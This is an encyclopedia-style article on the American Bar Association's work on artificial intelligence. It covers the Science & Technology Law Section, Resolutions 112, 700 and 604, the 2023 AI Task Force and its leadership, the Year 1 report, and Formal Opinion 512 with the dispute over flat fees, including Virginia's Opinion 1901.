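# The ABA Science & Technology Law Section and the American Bar Association's Wider Work on AI

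## AI work in the American Bar Association before the Task Force, 2007 to 2023

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary national association of lawyers in the United States. The states license and discipline lawyers, and the ABA's recommendations are not binding, though courts and legislatures often take notice of them. Several ABA bodies work on artificial intelligence (AI), and none is in charge. The Science & Technology Law Section (SciTech) has done so the longest. Other parts of the association, including its ethics committee and Business Law Section, have also published on AI. In August 2023, the ABA's president, Mary Smith, created a temporary Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence (the AI Task Force). By then, SciTech had worked on AI for about sixteen years, and the ABA had three resolutions on it.

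### How the ABA is built, and who speaks for it

The American Bar Association's *Report on the ABA Annual Meeting* (2019) summarizes a speech in which Patricia Lee Refo, the incoming president-elect, said the ABA had 3,500 entities. Sections are the permanent ones that lawyers join by field of interest. Any ABA member could join SciTech for $60 a year, according to its quarterly magazine, *The SciTech Lawyer* (2024).

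Standing committees are smaller, and the ABA's bylaws list them by name, so closing one requires amending them. In August 2019 the ABA closed two this way, one on governmental affairs and one on the judicial system. The ethics committee, which publishes formal opinions on lawyers' duties, is also a standing committee.

A task force can last for years, although it is in principle temporary and its members serve short terms. The ABA's Cybersecurity Legal Task Force was already at work in 2012, and Kirk Nahra joined it in 2024. His term was one year, according to *Kirk Nahra Appointed to ABA's Cybersecurity Legal Task Force* (2024), a notice from WilmerHale, the law firm where he is a partner.

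The House of Delegates, rather than any of these bodies, makes ABA policy. It has several hundred members (one vote in August 2019 split 223 to 223) and meets in February and August. The House also elects the officers and the Board of Governors, and it creates and closes sections and committees, according to the ABA Journal's *Executive Director's Report*. To propose a policy, a body submits a resolution, often a single sentence beginning "Resolved", with a longer supporting report. A delegate moves the resolution and the House votes. The House adopts only the resolution, and the report remains the work of its sponsors.

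In November 2012 the Board of Governors approved five principles on cybersecurity, and the blog post *ABA Adopts New Cybersecurity Policy* (2012) treated them as ABA policy from that moment. But the House's vote matters even to the ABA's president. In August 2023 Lucy Thomson, a former SciTech chair who went on to chair the AI Task Force, introduced a cybersecurity resolution by telling delegates that it would supply "the policy needed for the ABA president to speak on cyber issues". The ABA Journal reported the remark in *'Cybersecurity is a journey,' and lawyers' knowledge must be up to date* (2023).

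A section that wants to address the government without a vote of the House speaks in its own name. SciTech did so in 2019, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, was collecting views on the government's role in setting AI standards. On June 10, SciTech's chair, William B. Baker, submitted the *Comments of the American Bar Association Section of Science & Technology Law* (2019). The covering letter and the head of the text both included a disclaimer that neither the House nor the Board had approved these views and that they should not be taken as the ABA's position.

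SciTech wanted industry to lead on AI standards and NIST to participate with restraint, because the agency risked "front-running" a consensus that companies had not yet reached. SciTech also opposed standards that would act as trade barriers, impose one country's ethics on others, or substitute for new laws.

Much of the rest concerned lawyers. SciTech reviewed the parts of the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct that are relevant to AI. The Model Rules are a template and bind lawyers only in states that adopt them. The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand a tool's benefits and risks before using it. Confidentiality is at issue when client information goes to an outside vendor. A rule against discrimination gives lawyers a reason to ask what data the software was trained on.

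SciTech's boldest interpretation concerned Rule 5.3, which covers the supervision of nonlawyers. In 2012 the ABA had changed "Assistants" to "Assistance" in the rule's title, and SciTech took this to mean that the rule covers helpers "whether human or not". Under that interpretation, a lawyer must supervise software and check that its work is accurate and complete. The sources SciTech cited only partly support this. The ABA commission that proposed the change had written about nonlawyers outside the firm, while the extension to machines comes from two practitioners' papers and a law review note. A section may publish such an interpretation, but it does not commit the House or the ethics committee.

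### From the first committee to Resolution 112

SciTech set up an AI committee in the 2007–08 bar year (the ABA's working year, which starts in August). The ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence, in *Addressing the Legal Challenges of AI* (2024), calls it the first in the association. Thomson chaired that Task Force, so this is partly SciTech's own account of its history. The Task Force also credits the Business Law Section with the 2019 book *The Law of Artificial Intelligence and Smart Machines*, edited by Ted Claypoole, who later became a vice chair of the Task Force.

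Two months after writing to NIST, SciTech asked the House to adopt a policy on AI. Richard L. Field of New Jersey moved Resolution 112 for the Section, and on August 12, 2019 the House adopted it with one revision. In the resolution, the ABA urges courts and lawyers to address the ethical and legal issues of using AI in the practice of law, including bias, the explainability and transparency of automated decisions, "ethical and beneficial usage", and the oversight of AI and the vendors that sell it.

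The House's only revision to SciTech's draft was to add "in the practice of law", which limited the policy to the legal profession's own use of AI. SciTech's wording could have covered any legal question about AI that a court or lawyer might meet, including one about a client's self-driving truck. The legal technology site LawNext, however, called the change minor.

LawNext also found the resolution "brief and short on details", which is fair. The details were in SciTech's supporting report, which is summarized in Patrick Law Group's *The ABA Speaks on AI*. The report covered much the same duties as SciTech's NIST comments and added the duty to charge reasonable fees. If AI would make a job far cheaper, a lawyer who doesn't use it may have trouble showing that the bill is reasonable. Lawyers might therefore need to discuss a decision not to use AI with the client, just as they would a decision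 to use it. The report advised against "black box" products, which give no reasons for their output, and suggested questions to ask vendors.

SciTech meant this to be a beginning, and told the House that it would work with other ABA bodies to study a possible model standard for the legal and ethical use of AI by courts and lawyers. In *The ABA Tackles Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, Nelson and Simek (2020) expected a SciTech working group to write guidelines and perhaps bring the standard back to the House for adoption. The standard seems never to have reached the House. In August 2024, the ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence listed three ABA resolutions on AI, none of which was a model standard for lawyers.

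In 2020 SciTech held the first Artificial Intelligence & Robotics National Institute, which the Task Force's account describes as the first ABA conference on AI. It became an annual two-day program on developments in law and policy, with advice for practitioners.

In February 2022, the ABA adopted the second of the three resolutions, Resolution 700, which urged governments not to use pretrial risk assessment tools unless the data behind them is public and has been validated to show that it is free of bias. These tools estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The resolution extended the ABA's work on AI beyond lawyers' own software, but only to one kind of tool in one kind of criminal proceeding.

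### Resolution 604 and the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force

The ABA's first policy on AI in general came from its Cybersecurity Legal Task Force. The ABA set up this body to help lawyers protect their practices and their clients' confidential information, and to give the association a voice in the national debate on cyber threats, according to the ABA Journal's *Digital Dangers*. The cybersecurity task force produced the five principles of November 2012. WilmerHale counted 29 sections with representatives on it in 2024. SciTech has its own seat, which Donata Stroink-Skillrud held when she appeared on the *American Bar Association* episode of the podcast ADCG on Privacy & Cybersecurity.

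The incoming ABA president appoints the members of the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force, and some serve for years. Sensei Enterprises' *Sharon Nelson Appointed Member of ABA’s Cybersecurity Legal Task Force Again!* (2014) announced the third consecutive appointment of Sharon Nelson, who later wrote about Resolution 112. Thomson was a founding member. She chaired SciTech in 2012–13, according to a biography on the website of the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, so she led the Section while the task force was new.

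On February 6, 2023 the House adopted this task force's Resolution 604. It differs from Resolution 112 on nearly every point.

| | Resolution 112 | Resolution 604 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 12, 2019 | February 6, 2023 |
| Sponsor | SciTech | Cybersecurity Legal Task Force |
| Addressees | Courts and lawyers | Organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI; Congress, federal agencies, state legislatures and regulators |
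| AI covered | AI in the practice of law | Any AI system |
| What the ABA urges | Address the ethical and legal issues | Follow three guidelines, and write them into laws and standards |

The first guideline in the American Bar Association's *Resolution 604* (2023) is that AI products and services should be "subject to human authority, oversight, and control". It applies to "Developers", a term that here includes integrators, suppliers and operators. A company that buys and runs a hiring tool therefore counts as a developer, and so presumably does a law firm that uses an AI research assistant, though a footnote states that the resolution does not change lawyers' professional duties. The guideline does not specify how much oversight is enough.

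The second guideline makes people and organizations accountable for the consequences of their use of AI, including legally cognizable injury. The drafters reason that robots and algorithms are property and cannot be sued as people and corporations can, so blaming the algorithm would leave an injured person with no one to claim against. Their examples of what can go wrong include a résumé-screening program that Amazon dropped because it discriminated against women applying for technical jobs, and commercial facial analysis software with an error rate of 0.8 percent for light-skinned men and 34.7 percent for dark-skinned women.

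But the guideline ends with an exception for those who "have taken reasonable measures to mitigate against that harm or injury". That brings it closer to ordinary negligence, under which a careful defendant is not liable, than to strict liability, under which care is no defense. If everyone involved was careful and the system still hurt someone, the guideline would appear to hold nobody accountable, and the victim would bear the loss. The sponsors insisted that responsibility must not shift to a computer, but they did not address the case in which nobody is responsible.

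Under the third guideline, developers should ensure transparency and traceability, while protecting intellectual property, by documenting key decisions about the design and risk of their data sets, procedures and outcomes. In the supporting report, the American Bar Association sponsors treat transparency and traceability as separate ideas. Transparency means that people should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to understand and challenge its results. Traceability means keeping records, made at the time, of such things as where the training data came from, which risks the builders assessed, what trade-offs they accepted and what went wrong in testing. Engineers can use those records to find the root cause of a failure, and courts can use them to decide who was at fault.

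The text that the House adopted calls on developers to document their work, but not to show the record to the people affected, such as someone refused a loan. The requirement also fits awkwardly with the broad definition of a developer, which includes operators who bought a finished product and cannot document design decisions that someone else made.

Resolution 604 was largely drafted before ChatGPT's release. The drafting took about a year, and the sponsors voted for the resolution on December 2, 2022, within days of the release. Its report lists Watson, AlphaGo and self-driving cars among its examples of AI and mentions ChatGPT in a footnote about client confidentiality. According to the Federalist Society (2023), a conservative and libertarian lawyers' organization, Al Harvey of the Senior Lawyers Division said on the floor that law professors were having trouble with students who used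 ChatGPT, and argued that the ABA needed a policy to get "a seat at the table".

SciTech had a modest formal role as one of the resolution's four co-sponsors, with the Antitrust Law Section, the Tort Trial and Insurance Practice Section and the Standing Committee on Law and National Security. According to the information form attached to the resolution, SciTech voted last, on December 20, 2022, eighteen days after the sponsor. The co-chairs of the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force, Claudia Rast and Maureen Kelly, signed the report. The sponsors referred the text to the Business Law Section, among other bodies, but that section did not co-sponsor it.

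The Section's informal part was larger, mostly because of Thomson. She introduced the resolution as a delegate of the District of Columbia Bar, and her biography names her as a co-author. The ABA Journal's *ABA House adopts 3 guidelines to improve use of artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that she told the House a broad group of AI experts from across the association had spent the past year on it. It is unclear how many of them were SciTech people. The ABA Journal's *ABA's AI task force will provide lawyers with practical tips* says she followed the rise of AI as a member of the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force. That may fully explain why a cybersecurity body sponsored an AI policy, since she was working on the subject there and the task force already had members from most of the sections whose support she would want.

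The two bodies kept to this arrangement at the next meeting of the House, in August 2023. The Cybersecurity Legal Task Force submitted three more resolutions, all on cybersecurity, and the House approved them. SciTech co-sponsored the ones addressed to lawyers and to law schools, but not the one addressed to Congress.

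## The Task Force's first year and the Section's part in it, 2023 to 2024

### How the Task Force began

In the months before August 2023, Lucy Thomson and her colleague Laura Possessky talked with Mary Smith, then the ABA's president-elect, about an association-wide task force on AI and the practice of law. Thomson had chaired SciTech a decade earlier, and Possessky was its chair by the time the Task Force began work. The ABA Journal reported that the two started the discussion, while Thomson recalled that Smith "asked us to consider" whether a task force would be a good idea, so it is unclear who first had the idea. They then spent several months with Smith deciding what the task force would study and who would be on it.

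Smith launched the Task Force at the August 2023 annual meeting in Denver, one of her first acts as president, and the ABA put out a press release on August 28. Legal Dive quoted Smith's reasons for making Thomson chair, including Thomson's legal and technical knowledge, experience in government and business, and record as "a proven ABA leader".

Accounts differed on where the Task Force came from. Weber (2023), in *ABA forms AI task force drawing on legal group’s cybersecurity expertise*, linked it to the ABA's earlier work on cyber threats. The Federalist Society's *ABA Creates Artificial Intelligence Task Force* presented it as Smith's answer to the delegate who had argued in the debate on Resolution 604 that the ABA needed a seat at the table. Possessky (2023), in *Message from the Chair*, told SciTech's members that many of their past chairs and leaders were "leading this important work".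 All three accounts are defensible, largely because Thomson had worked on cybersecurity, on Resolution 604 and in SciTech.

The Task Force's mission was to address AI's impact on the legal profession and the related ethical questions, offer insights on developing and using AI responsibly, and identify ways to manage its risks. The mission did not include writing ABA policy, and a year later Resolution 604 was still the newest ABA resolution on the Task Force's list.

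The Task Force started with six subjects: the legal profession, access to justice, governance, legal education, risk management, and the challenges of AI, which came to mean generative AI. By August 2024 it had a working group on each of them, plus one on the courts and one on communications.

### Officers and members

Three of the four officers in September 2023 were past or current leaders of SciTech: Thomson, Possessky and Cynthia Cwik, another past chair. The fourth, James Sandman, was president emeritus of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

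By August 2024 the Task Force had seven leaders. Ted Claypoole and Roland Trope had become vice chairs, and Ruth Hill Bro was in charge of relations with other ABA bodies. Bro was another past SciTech chair, according to *Proceedings of the 16th Annual ABA Science & Technology Law Section*, an account of a SciTech committee's conference (Adney-Schell, 2023).

Claypoole and Trope had ties to other parts of the ABA. Claypoole, who edited the Business Law Section's 2019 book on AI, had chaired that section's Cyberspace Law Committee and sat on its council, according to Business Law Today's *Theodore Claypoole*. Trope had written a chapter on AI-controlled vehicles for the same book. A biography on the website of the bookseller Schweitzer Online lists him as co-chair of the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force's AI subcommittee from 2021. The cybersecurity task force therefore had a group working on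 AI before ChatGPT came out and before the task force sponsored Resolution 604.

| Leader | Post on the AI Task Force | Known posts in SciTech, the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force or the Business Law Section |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy Thomson | Chair | SciTech chair, 2012–13, and delegate in 2024; founding member, Cybersecurity Legal Task Force |
| Laura Possessky | Vice chair; communications | SciTech chair, 2023–24 |
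| Cynthia Cwik | Vice chair; governance, generative AI, legal education | Past SciTech chair |
| James Sandman | Vice chair; access to justice | None |
| Ted Claypoole | Vice chair; practice of law | Business Law Section committee chair and council member |
| Roland Trope | Vice chair; risk management | Co-chair of the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force's AI subcommittee; co-host of the Business Law Section's AI podcast |
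| Ruth Hill Bro | Entity liaison leader; communications | Past SciTech chair |

While leading the Task Force, Thomson was also one of the SciTech Section's two delegates, according to the masthead of *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the spring issue of The SciTech Lawyer.

SciTech was less prominent in the rest of the Task Force. Between September 2023 and August 2024, the Task Force's roster grew from 37 people to 50, mostly because the advisory council grew from 13 to 24. The number of members rose from 17 to 19, and the number of special advisers stayed at seven. At least seven people on the council were current or retired judges. Two of them, Scott Schlegel and Herbert Dixon, led the working group on the courts with Maura Grossman, a computer science professor.

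Two people on the council had chaired SciTech. Thomas Smedinghoff chaired it in 1999–2000 and later co-chaired the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force. He also chaired a Business Law Section task force on identity management. Stephen Wu chaired SciTech in 2010–11, according to RSA Conference's *Stephen Wu*, and Santa Clara Law credits him with helping to start the Section's AI committee in 2007. Among the ordinary members, Eric Hibbard, a security specialist at Samsung Semiconductor, served on both SciTech's council and the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force, according to a biography from PLI, which trains lawyers.

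At least six of the 50 people had chaired SciTech. They made up about an eighth of the roster but more than half of its leadership. The special advisers were prominent outsiders. Legal News' *ABA forms task force to study impact of AI on legal profession* lists among them Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, Seth Waxman, a former solicitor general, and three members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president.

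### How the ABA's bodies shared the work

The ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence dealt with the rest of the ABA through liaisons. It arranged for them and AI groups from the state bars to meet regularly and contribute to its work. In its Year 1 report, the Task Force thanked the liaisons as a group, separately from the 50 people on its roster, and printed the roster without section affiliations. Thomson and Cwik therefore seem to have served as individuals and not as SciTech's representatives. Members of the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force, by contrast, represent their sections.

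Most of the Task Force's own events in its first year were webinars. In the first, on September 28, 2023, Cwik interviewed Reva Schwartz of NIST about the agency's framework for managing AI risk. Later webinars covered large law firms, deepfakes, copyright, law schools and the courts. In June 2024, Cwik interviewed Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute. Many of the speakers came from the Task Force's roster. Schwartz and Andrew Perlman, the law school dean whom Cwik interviewed about legal education, were both on the advisory council.

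The ABA put the recordings on a web page under the president's office, together with cases, reports and policy statements from elsewhere. The Task Force also meant the page to be a directory where lawyers could find out what each ABA body was doing on AI. The ABA used the page to ask for donations to the Task Force.

Meanwhile, the sections kept their own programs. The Business Law Section had been running its AI podcast since May 2022. The Section of Intellectual Property Law had its own AI task force, the Civil Rights and Social Justice Section surveyed the effects of AI on low-income and marginalized people, and the Center for Innovation held its first summit on AI and legal practice in 2024. The Task Force did not take over these programs, some of which predated it. It added some joint projects, such as one with business lawyers in the Young Lawyers Division, who were preparing model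 contract terms for organizations that adopt AI.

At the August 2023 meeting in Denver, the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force presented a panel called "The AI Trap: The Missing Guardrails for Lawyers". The AI Task Force is listed as a co-sponsor, but Smith launched it at that same meeting, so the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force presumably did most of the planning. The speakers were Thomson, the AI specialist Lance Eliot, and Dazza Greenwood of MIT, who was also on the AI Task Force. Greenwood had spoken on generative AI at a SciTech committee's conference that April.

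### The National Institute and the book

SciTech presented its fifth AI and Robotics National Institute on October 9 and 10, 2023, at Santa Clara University's law school, and the Task Force co-sponsored it. Santa Clara Law's *ABA AI & ROBOTICS 2023* (2023) advertised sessions on deepfakes, fraud, intellectual property, employment, drones and the ethics of using generative AI in legal practice.

Seven people from the Task Force spoke there: Wu (who chaired the institute), Bro, Claypoole, Cwik, Hibbard, Patrick Huston and Thomson. Four of them were past SciTech chairs and Hibbard was on the SciTech council, so most of the seven could have been on the program even without the Task Force. Wu's law firm was one of the event's three financial supporters.

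Possessky told SciTech's members that the institute had framed critical issues for the Task Force to explore. That gives the Section a little too much credit, because the Task Force had published its list of subjects more than a month earlier, and Thomson and Possessky had been working on that list with Smith before then. The institute did not set the working groups' agenda, though it may well have given them material.

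The Task Force also continued the Section's involvement in the RSA Conference, a large annual security conference in San Francisco. SciTech's information security committee had held its own meeting just before the conference since 2007. In April 2023, four months before the Task Force began, Bro, Cwik and Thomson appeared on a panel there as past SciTech chairs. In May 2024, ten people from the Task Force spoke at the conference.

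The largest joint product was a book, *Artificial Intelligence: Legal Issues, Policy, and Practical Strategies* (Cwik, Suarez and Thomson, 2024), which collected work by more than 40 contributors for lawyers, judges and executives. SciTech unveiled it on August 1, 2024, at the ABA's annual meeting in Chicago. Cwik said in a Law360 interview, *'AI Is Here To Stay,' Co-Editor Of New ABA Book Says*, that contributors sent in their chapters in December or January, and that the three editors spent hundreds of hours on them and finished in May.

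Sources credit the book differently. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Steptoe, Christopher Suarez's law firm, names SciTech as the publisher and describes the book as a collaboration between the Section and the Task Force. Suarez's biography in The SciTech Lawyer simply calls it a SciTech book.

The book owes more to SciTech than to the Task Force. Two of the three editors were Task Force officers, but all three were SciTech people, including Suarez, the Section's budget officer. The book also followed the model of a volume on the Internet of Things (everyday devices connected to a network) that the Section published in 2019. That volume had the same subtitle, and Suarez and Thomson were among its editors. The Task Force did contribute, however. Karen Silverman of its advisory council wrote a chapter with Cwik and Joseph Blass, which the Task Force then cited in the governance part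 of its report.

### The Year 1 report

The Task Force released its report on August 5, 2024. Much of it is an introduction for lawyers new to AI, with chapters on legal practice, ethics, the courts, access to justice, education, risk and governance. The chapter on practice is mostly about what the Task Force calls extractive AI, which answers questions from a fixed set of documents, such as the depositions in a lawsuit, and does not search the internet. The Task Force considered this the most common kind of AI in law firms and legal departments at the time.

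The special advisers contributed short statements. Daniel Ho of Stanford wrote that legal AI products had hallucinated, or made things up, in 17 to 33 percent of answers to a set of difficult questions, and called for public benchmarks. Ivan Fong, general counsel of the medical device company Medtronic, wanted courts and bar associations to move faster on guidance, standards and tests.

The report's original data came from a survey of law schools. Only 29 schools took part, according to the ABA Journal's *How is AI affecting courts and law practice?* Of these, 55 percent (about 16) offered classes dedicated to AI, and 83 percent (about 24) offered clinics or other opportunities for students to learn to use it. Schools that already taught AI had more reason to reply. The sample is too small to support Smith's claim, in the letter that opens the report, that the survey showed AI having a significant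 impact on legal education.

The Task Force was more critical of the courts. Judges had issued dozens of standing orders on lawyers' use of AI, and their requirements varied widely. The Task Force acknowledged the judges' concerns about confidentiality and ethics, but warned that inconsistent and vague orders could discourage both lawyers and people without lawyers from using helpful tools.

Two people on the roster, Grossman and retired federal judge Paul Grimm, made the most detailed proposal in the report. They suggested two changes to Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers how a party shows that evidence is what the party claims.

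One proposed change covers evidence that both sides agree came from an AI system. The current rule requires proof that a process produces an accurate result. Grossman and Grimm would replace "accurate" with "valid and reliable", because a system can sometimes be right without being dependable. The party offering the evidence would have to describe the software and show that it gave valid and reliable results in the case at hand.

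The other change covers suspected deepfakes. The party objecting to a recording would first have to show that it was more likely than not fabricated or altered. If they did, the party offering the recording would have to show that its value as proof outweighed its likely prejudicial effect.

Grossman and Grimm described these as procedural safeguards and saw no need for a higher standard of proof. Still, the deepfake proposal would be a considerable change. Judges ordinarily admit relevant evidence unless the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, but the proposal would put the burden on the party offering the recording. A recording that is probably fake could still reach the jury if the judge thought it valuable enough. The Task Force printed a summary of the proposal and attributed it to its two authors, but did not adopt the proposal.

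### Whether SciTech ran the Task Force

People from SciTech had a great deal of influence on the Task Force. Two of them helped design it and choose its members, and past or current Section chairs held four of its seven leading posts.

Few of the Section's leaders at the time, however, were on the Task Force. The spring 2024 masthead of The SciTech Lawyer lists nine officers, delegates and past chairs with a role that year, and only Possessky and Thomson were on the Task Force. The three co-chairs of SciTech's AI and Robotics Committee, Matthew Henshon, George Long and Luke Rushing, were not on its roster either. One would expect to find these people there first if the Section had been directing the Task Force.

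A simpler explanation for the overlap is that SciTech had worked on AI for longer than the rest of the ABA, so a president who wanted lawyers who knew both the technology and the ABA would find many of them there. The same people also tend to hold posts in several bodies. Lois Mermelstein, SciTech's vice chair in 2024, had no seat on the Task Force, but she co-chaired an AI subcommittee in the Business Law Section and was that section's liaison to SciTech.

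SciTech members described the Section as taking part in the Task Force. In the spring 2024 issue, Possessky called AI "an ABA priority" and SciTech "a part of these discussions". Joanne Charles, who chaired the Section's membership and diversity committee, was proud that Possessky and many other SciTech leaders belonged to the Task Force.

The Task Force had little authority, and what it had came from Smith. According to a disclaimer in the Year 1 report, the views in it are those of its authors, neither the House nor the Board had approved them, and nobody should take them as the position of the ABA "or any of its entities". The disclaimer cannot show who influenced the text, but it does mean that the report carried less formal weight than SciTech's 2019 letter to NIST, which was at least written on behalf of a section. The Task Force did not present all its members as authors of the report.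 Smith wrote in the report's opening letter that the Task Force would continue for another bar year.

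## Formal Opinion 512 and who gives ethics guidance, 2024 to 2026

On July 29, 2024, a week before the ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence released its Year 1 report, the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, "Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools". The opinion applied the Model Rules to lawyers who use generative AI, which produces new text or images in response to a prompt. The Task Force listed guidance that seven states and the District of Columbia had issued before the opinion.

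### Why the ethics committee wrote it

The ethics committee is responsible for interpreting the Model Rules and can publish a formal opinion without a vote of the House. SciTech could also interpret them, as it did in its 2019 letter to NIST, but only in its own name. The AI Task Force's mission included the ethical implications of AI, but none of its eight working groups was dedicated to legal ethics.

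A formal opinion has no force of its own in any state, because the states discipline lawyers under their own rules. But state courts and bars may find the committee's reasoning persuasive. *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance*, a 2026 ABA Journal column by the ABA's Governmental Affairs Office, notes that courts across the country have cited formal opinions when interpreting their own states' rules. State bars cite them too. For example, the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* cites Opinion 512 for the point that lawyers remain fully responsible for work they do with AI.

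The opinion lists ten committee members, including the chair, Bruce Green, a law professor at Fordham. None of them was among the Task Force's 50 people, or among the 25 others whom the Task Force thanked for speaking at its webinars and contributing to its reports. No known record shows that the ethics committee consulted SciTech or the Task Force, though their members may have talked informally.

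Wendy Muchman, a member of the committee who helped write Formal Opinion 512, spoke about generative AI at a conference on bar admissions in May 2024, almost three months before the opinion came out. She turned the talk into an article with the same title as the opinion, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Muchman, 2024), in which she called the guidance "thoughtful".

### What lawyers must do under the opinion

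Under the duty of competence, lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a particular AI tool can and cannot do, and keep that understanding current, though the committee did not expect them to become AI experts. How much of the output they must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the committee's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts need not read every contract if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, read those contracts, and found the summaries accurate. Lawyers may not leave it to AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims. The committee also thought that lawyers might eventually have to use AI to do certain tasks competently.

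The opinion is strictest about confidentiality. "Self-learning" tools learn from what users type in, so one client's information could turn up in an answer to somebody else, even a colleague in the same firm. Before entering client information into such a tool, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer has to explain why the tool is useful, what information will go into it, and how others might use that information against the client. A lawyer who uses AI only to generate ideas, and enters nothing about the client, does not need consent.

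Whether lawyers must otherwise tell clients that they use AI depends on the facts. They must if the client asks, if the terms of the engagement require it, or if the output will influence a significant decision, for example when a lawyer uses AI to estimate how a lawsuit will end.

Before filing anything in court, lawyers must check AI output and correct false citations, misstatements of law and fact, and misleading arguments. They must also find out whether the judge requires them to disclose their use of AI. Law firm managers must set clear policies on AI and make sure staff are trained. The committee mostly discusses supervising people and outside vendors, whereas SciTech argued in 2019 that Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise the software itself.

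On fees, the committee gave the example of a lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool, which then drafts a pleading. The lawyer may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the lawyer charges $400 an hour, takes 45 minutes to review the draft, and used to need four hours to write such a pleading. The bill would fall from $1,600 to $400, with $100 for the input and $300 for the review, and the lawyer may not charge the client any of the $1,200 difference.

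Lawyers may pass on a vendor's per-use charge at cost if they explain it to the client in advance. AI built into an ordinary word processor counts as overhead, which lawyers absorb. Lawyers may not bill a client for learning to use a tool that they will regularly use for other clients.

### The Task Force's ethics chapter

The Task Force's Year 1 report has a short chapter on the same duties, which refers readers to Opinion 512. The two texts are almost identical on competence, except that the committee wrote that lawyers "must" have a "reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the specific technology, and the Task Force wrote "should". The Task Force probably borrowed the sentence, since it cites the opinion. Because it had a week to do this, the match does not show that the committee shared a draft.

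The two also agree that lawyers must verify citations, protect the information they type into prompts, and take responsibility for the AI-assisted work of associates and paralegals. The committee was stricter about consent. The Task Force said lawyers need consent before revealing client information, but it did not say what they must explain to get it. It described a practical alternative that some firms had adopted, buying tools whose vendors say they delete prompts and do not train on them.

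The Task Force went further than the ethics committee on telling clients about AI. It wrote that lawyers have "a responsibility to explain to clients what technology is being used". Read literally, that applies to every matter, while under Opinion 512 the duty depends on the circumstances. A lawyer could follow Opinion 512 and still fall short of the Task Force's standard, but this would probably not matter much because the Task Force had no authority to interpret the Model Rules.

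The Task Force also covered deepfakes, which the committee did not. It said that if a client or a client's agent has used AI to fabricate evidence, the lawyer must question its authenticity before offering it in court or in settlement talks. This is oddly mild, since the Model Rules already forbid lawyers to offer evidence they know is false, but the advice is more useful when a lawyer only has suspicions. The Task Force added that lawyers may not exploit the "liar's dividend" by claiming that genuine evidence is fake.

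The Task Force warned lawyers who bill by the hour not to keep the savings from AI. It expected AI to bring more flat fees, where the client pays a fixed price for the job. It gave no warning about flat fees, so a lawyer who read only its chapter might think that they solve the problem. The ethics committee did not think they do, and its position on flat fees became the most disputed part of its opinion.

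### The dispute over flat fees

The committee wrote that if AI makes a task much faster, "it may be unreasonable under Rule 1.5" to charge the same flat fee as before. It supported this by quoting a statement that a fee for little or no work is unreasonable. In the example above, a lawyer who had always charged a flat $1,600 for the pleading might now have to charge less.

In *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, Josten (2025) objected that the committee assumed lawyer and client had not expected AI when they agreed on the fee. Josten argued that clients should presume a lawyer who has AI will use it, because otherwise a client who got a good result quickly could dispute the fee. The worry is reasonable, but firms can reduce the risk by stating in the engagement letter that they intend to use AI, as Josten recommended.

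Josten's other argument is weaker. He wrote that the committee defined a reasonable fee by the time the work takes, so a lawyer who wrote out a will by hand, taking five times as long, could justify a much larger fee. But the committee said only that charging the same fee for faster work "may" be unreasonable, and it applied all the factors in Rule 1.5, including skill and results as well as time. Even for hourly work, it followed an older ABA opinion that lets lawyers charge for time "reasonably expended", which would not cover writing by hand for no reason.

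LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* praises the committee for accepting AI as a legitimate tool and for its advice on confidentiality, but argues that it "misfires" on fees. Small firms often compete by offering flat fees, and with AI they could serve people who cannot afford a lawyer. They have less reason to adopt AI if they must give up the savings. The article quotes the lawyer Greg Siskind, who said that nobody makes a car manufacturer cut its prices because it uses robots, and asked why law should be different.

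One answer is that lawyers, unlike car manufacturers, are already required to charge reasonable prices, partly because many clients cannot judge what legal work is worth. Lower flat fees would directly improve poorer clients' access to justice, and would reduce it only if lawyers responded by not using AI. The article gives no figures on which effect is larger.

The most authoritative disagreement came from Virginia. On November 24, 2025, the state's supreme court approved the Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), under which it is "not per se unreasonable" to charge the same non-hourly fee with AI as without it. The Virginia bar reasoned that AI makes a job faster but may increase the skill it requires, because someone has to write the prompts, catch the errors and decide when to rely on the tool. In the bar's view, time should not be the "preeminent or determinative"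 factor in judging whether a fee is reasonable. Lawyers must still explain the fee adequately, and may need to explain more when their hours have dropped sharply.

The Virginia State Bar wrote that "contrary views" fail to appreciate the value of new technology, though it did not name Opinion 512. The two opinions are formally compatible, since a fee can be unreasonable in some cases without being unreasonable automatically, but they differ in emphasis. The ABA committee treated the time saved as a reason to doubt an unchanged fee, while Virginia told lawyers that they need not give up the benefit as long as clients still get value.

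Virginia's opinion prevails over Formal Opinion 512 within the state, but elsewhere both are only persuasive. In *Virginia's New Ethics Guidance*, Bays told Oklahoma lawyers that the Virginia opinion applies only in that state but recommended it as a thoughtful discussion.

The ABA's ethics committee does not appear to have replied to its critics. Its members sometimes disagree in public. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) reported that Muchman and Brian Faughnan dissented from part of Formal Opinion 516, on when a lawyer may drop a client. Both had been on the committee that issued Opinion 512, but nobody published a dissent from that opinion.

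### Newer guidance and calls to change the rules

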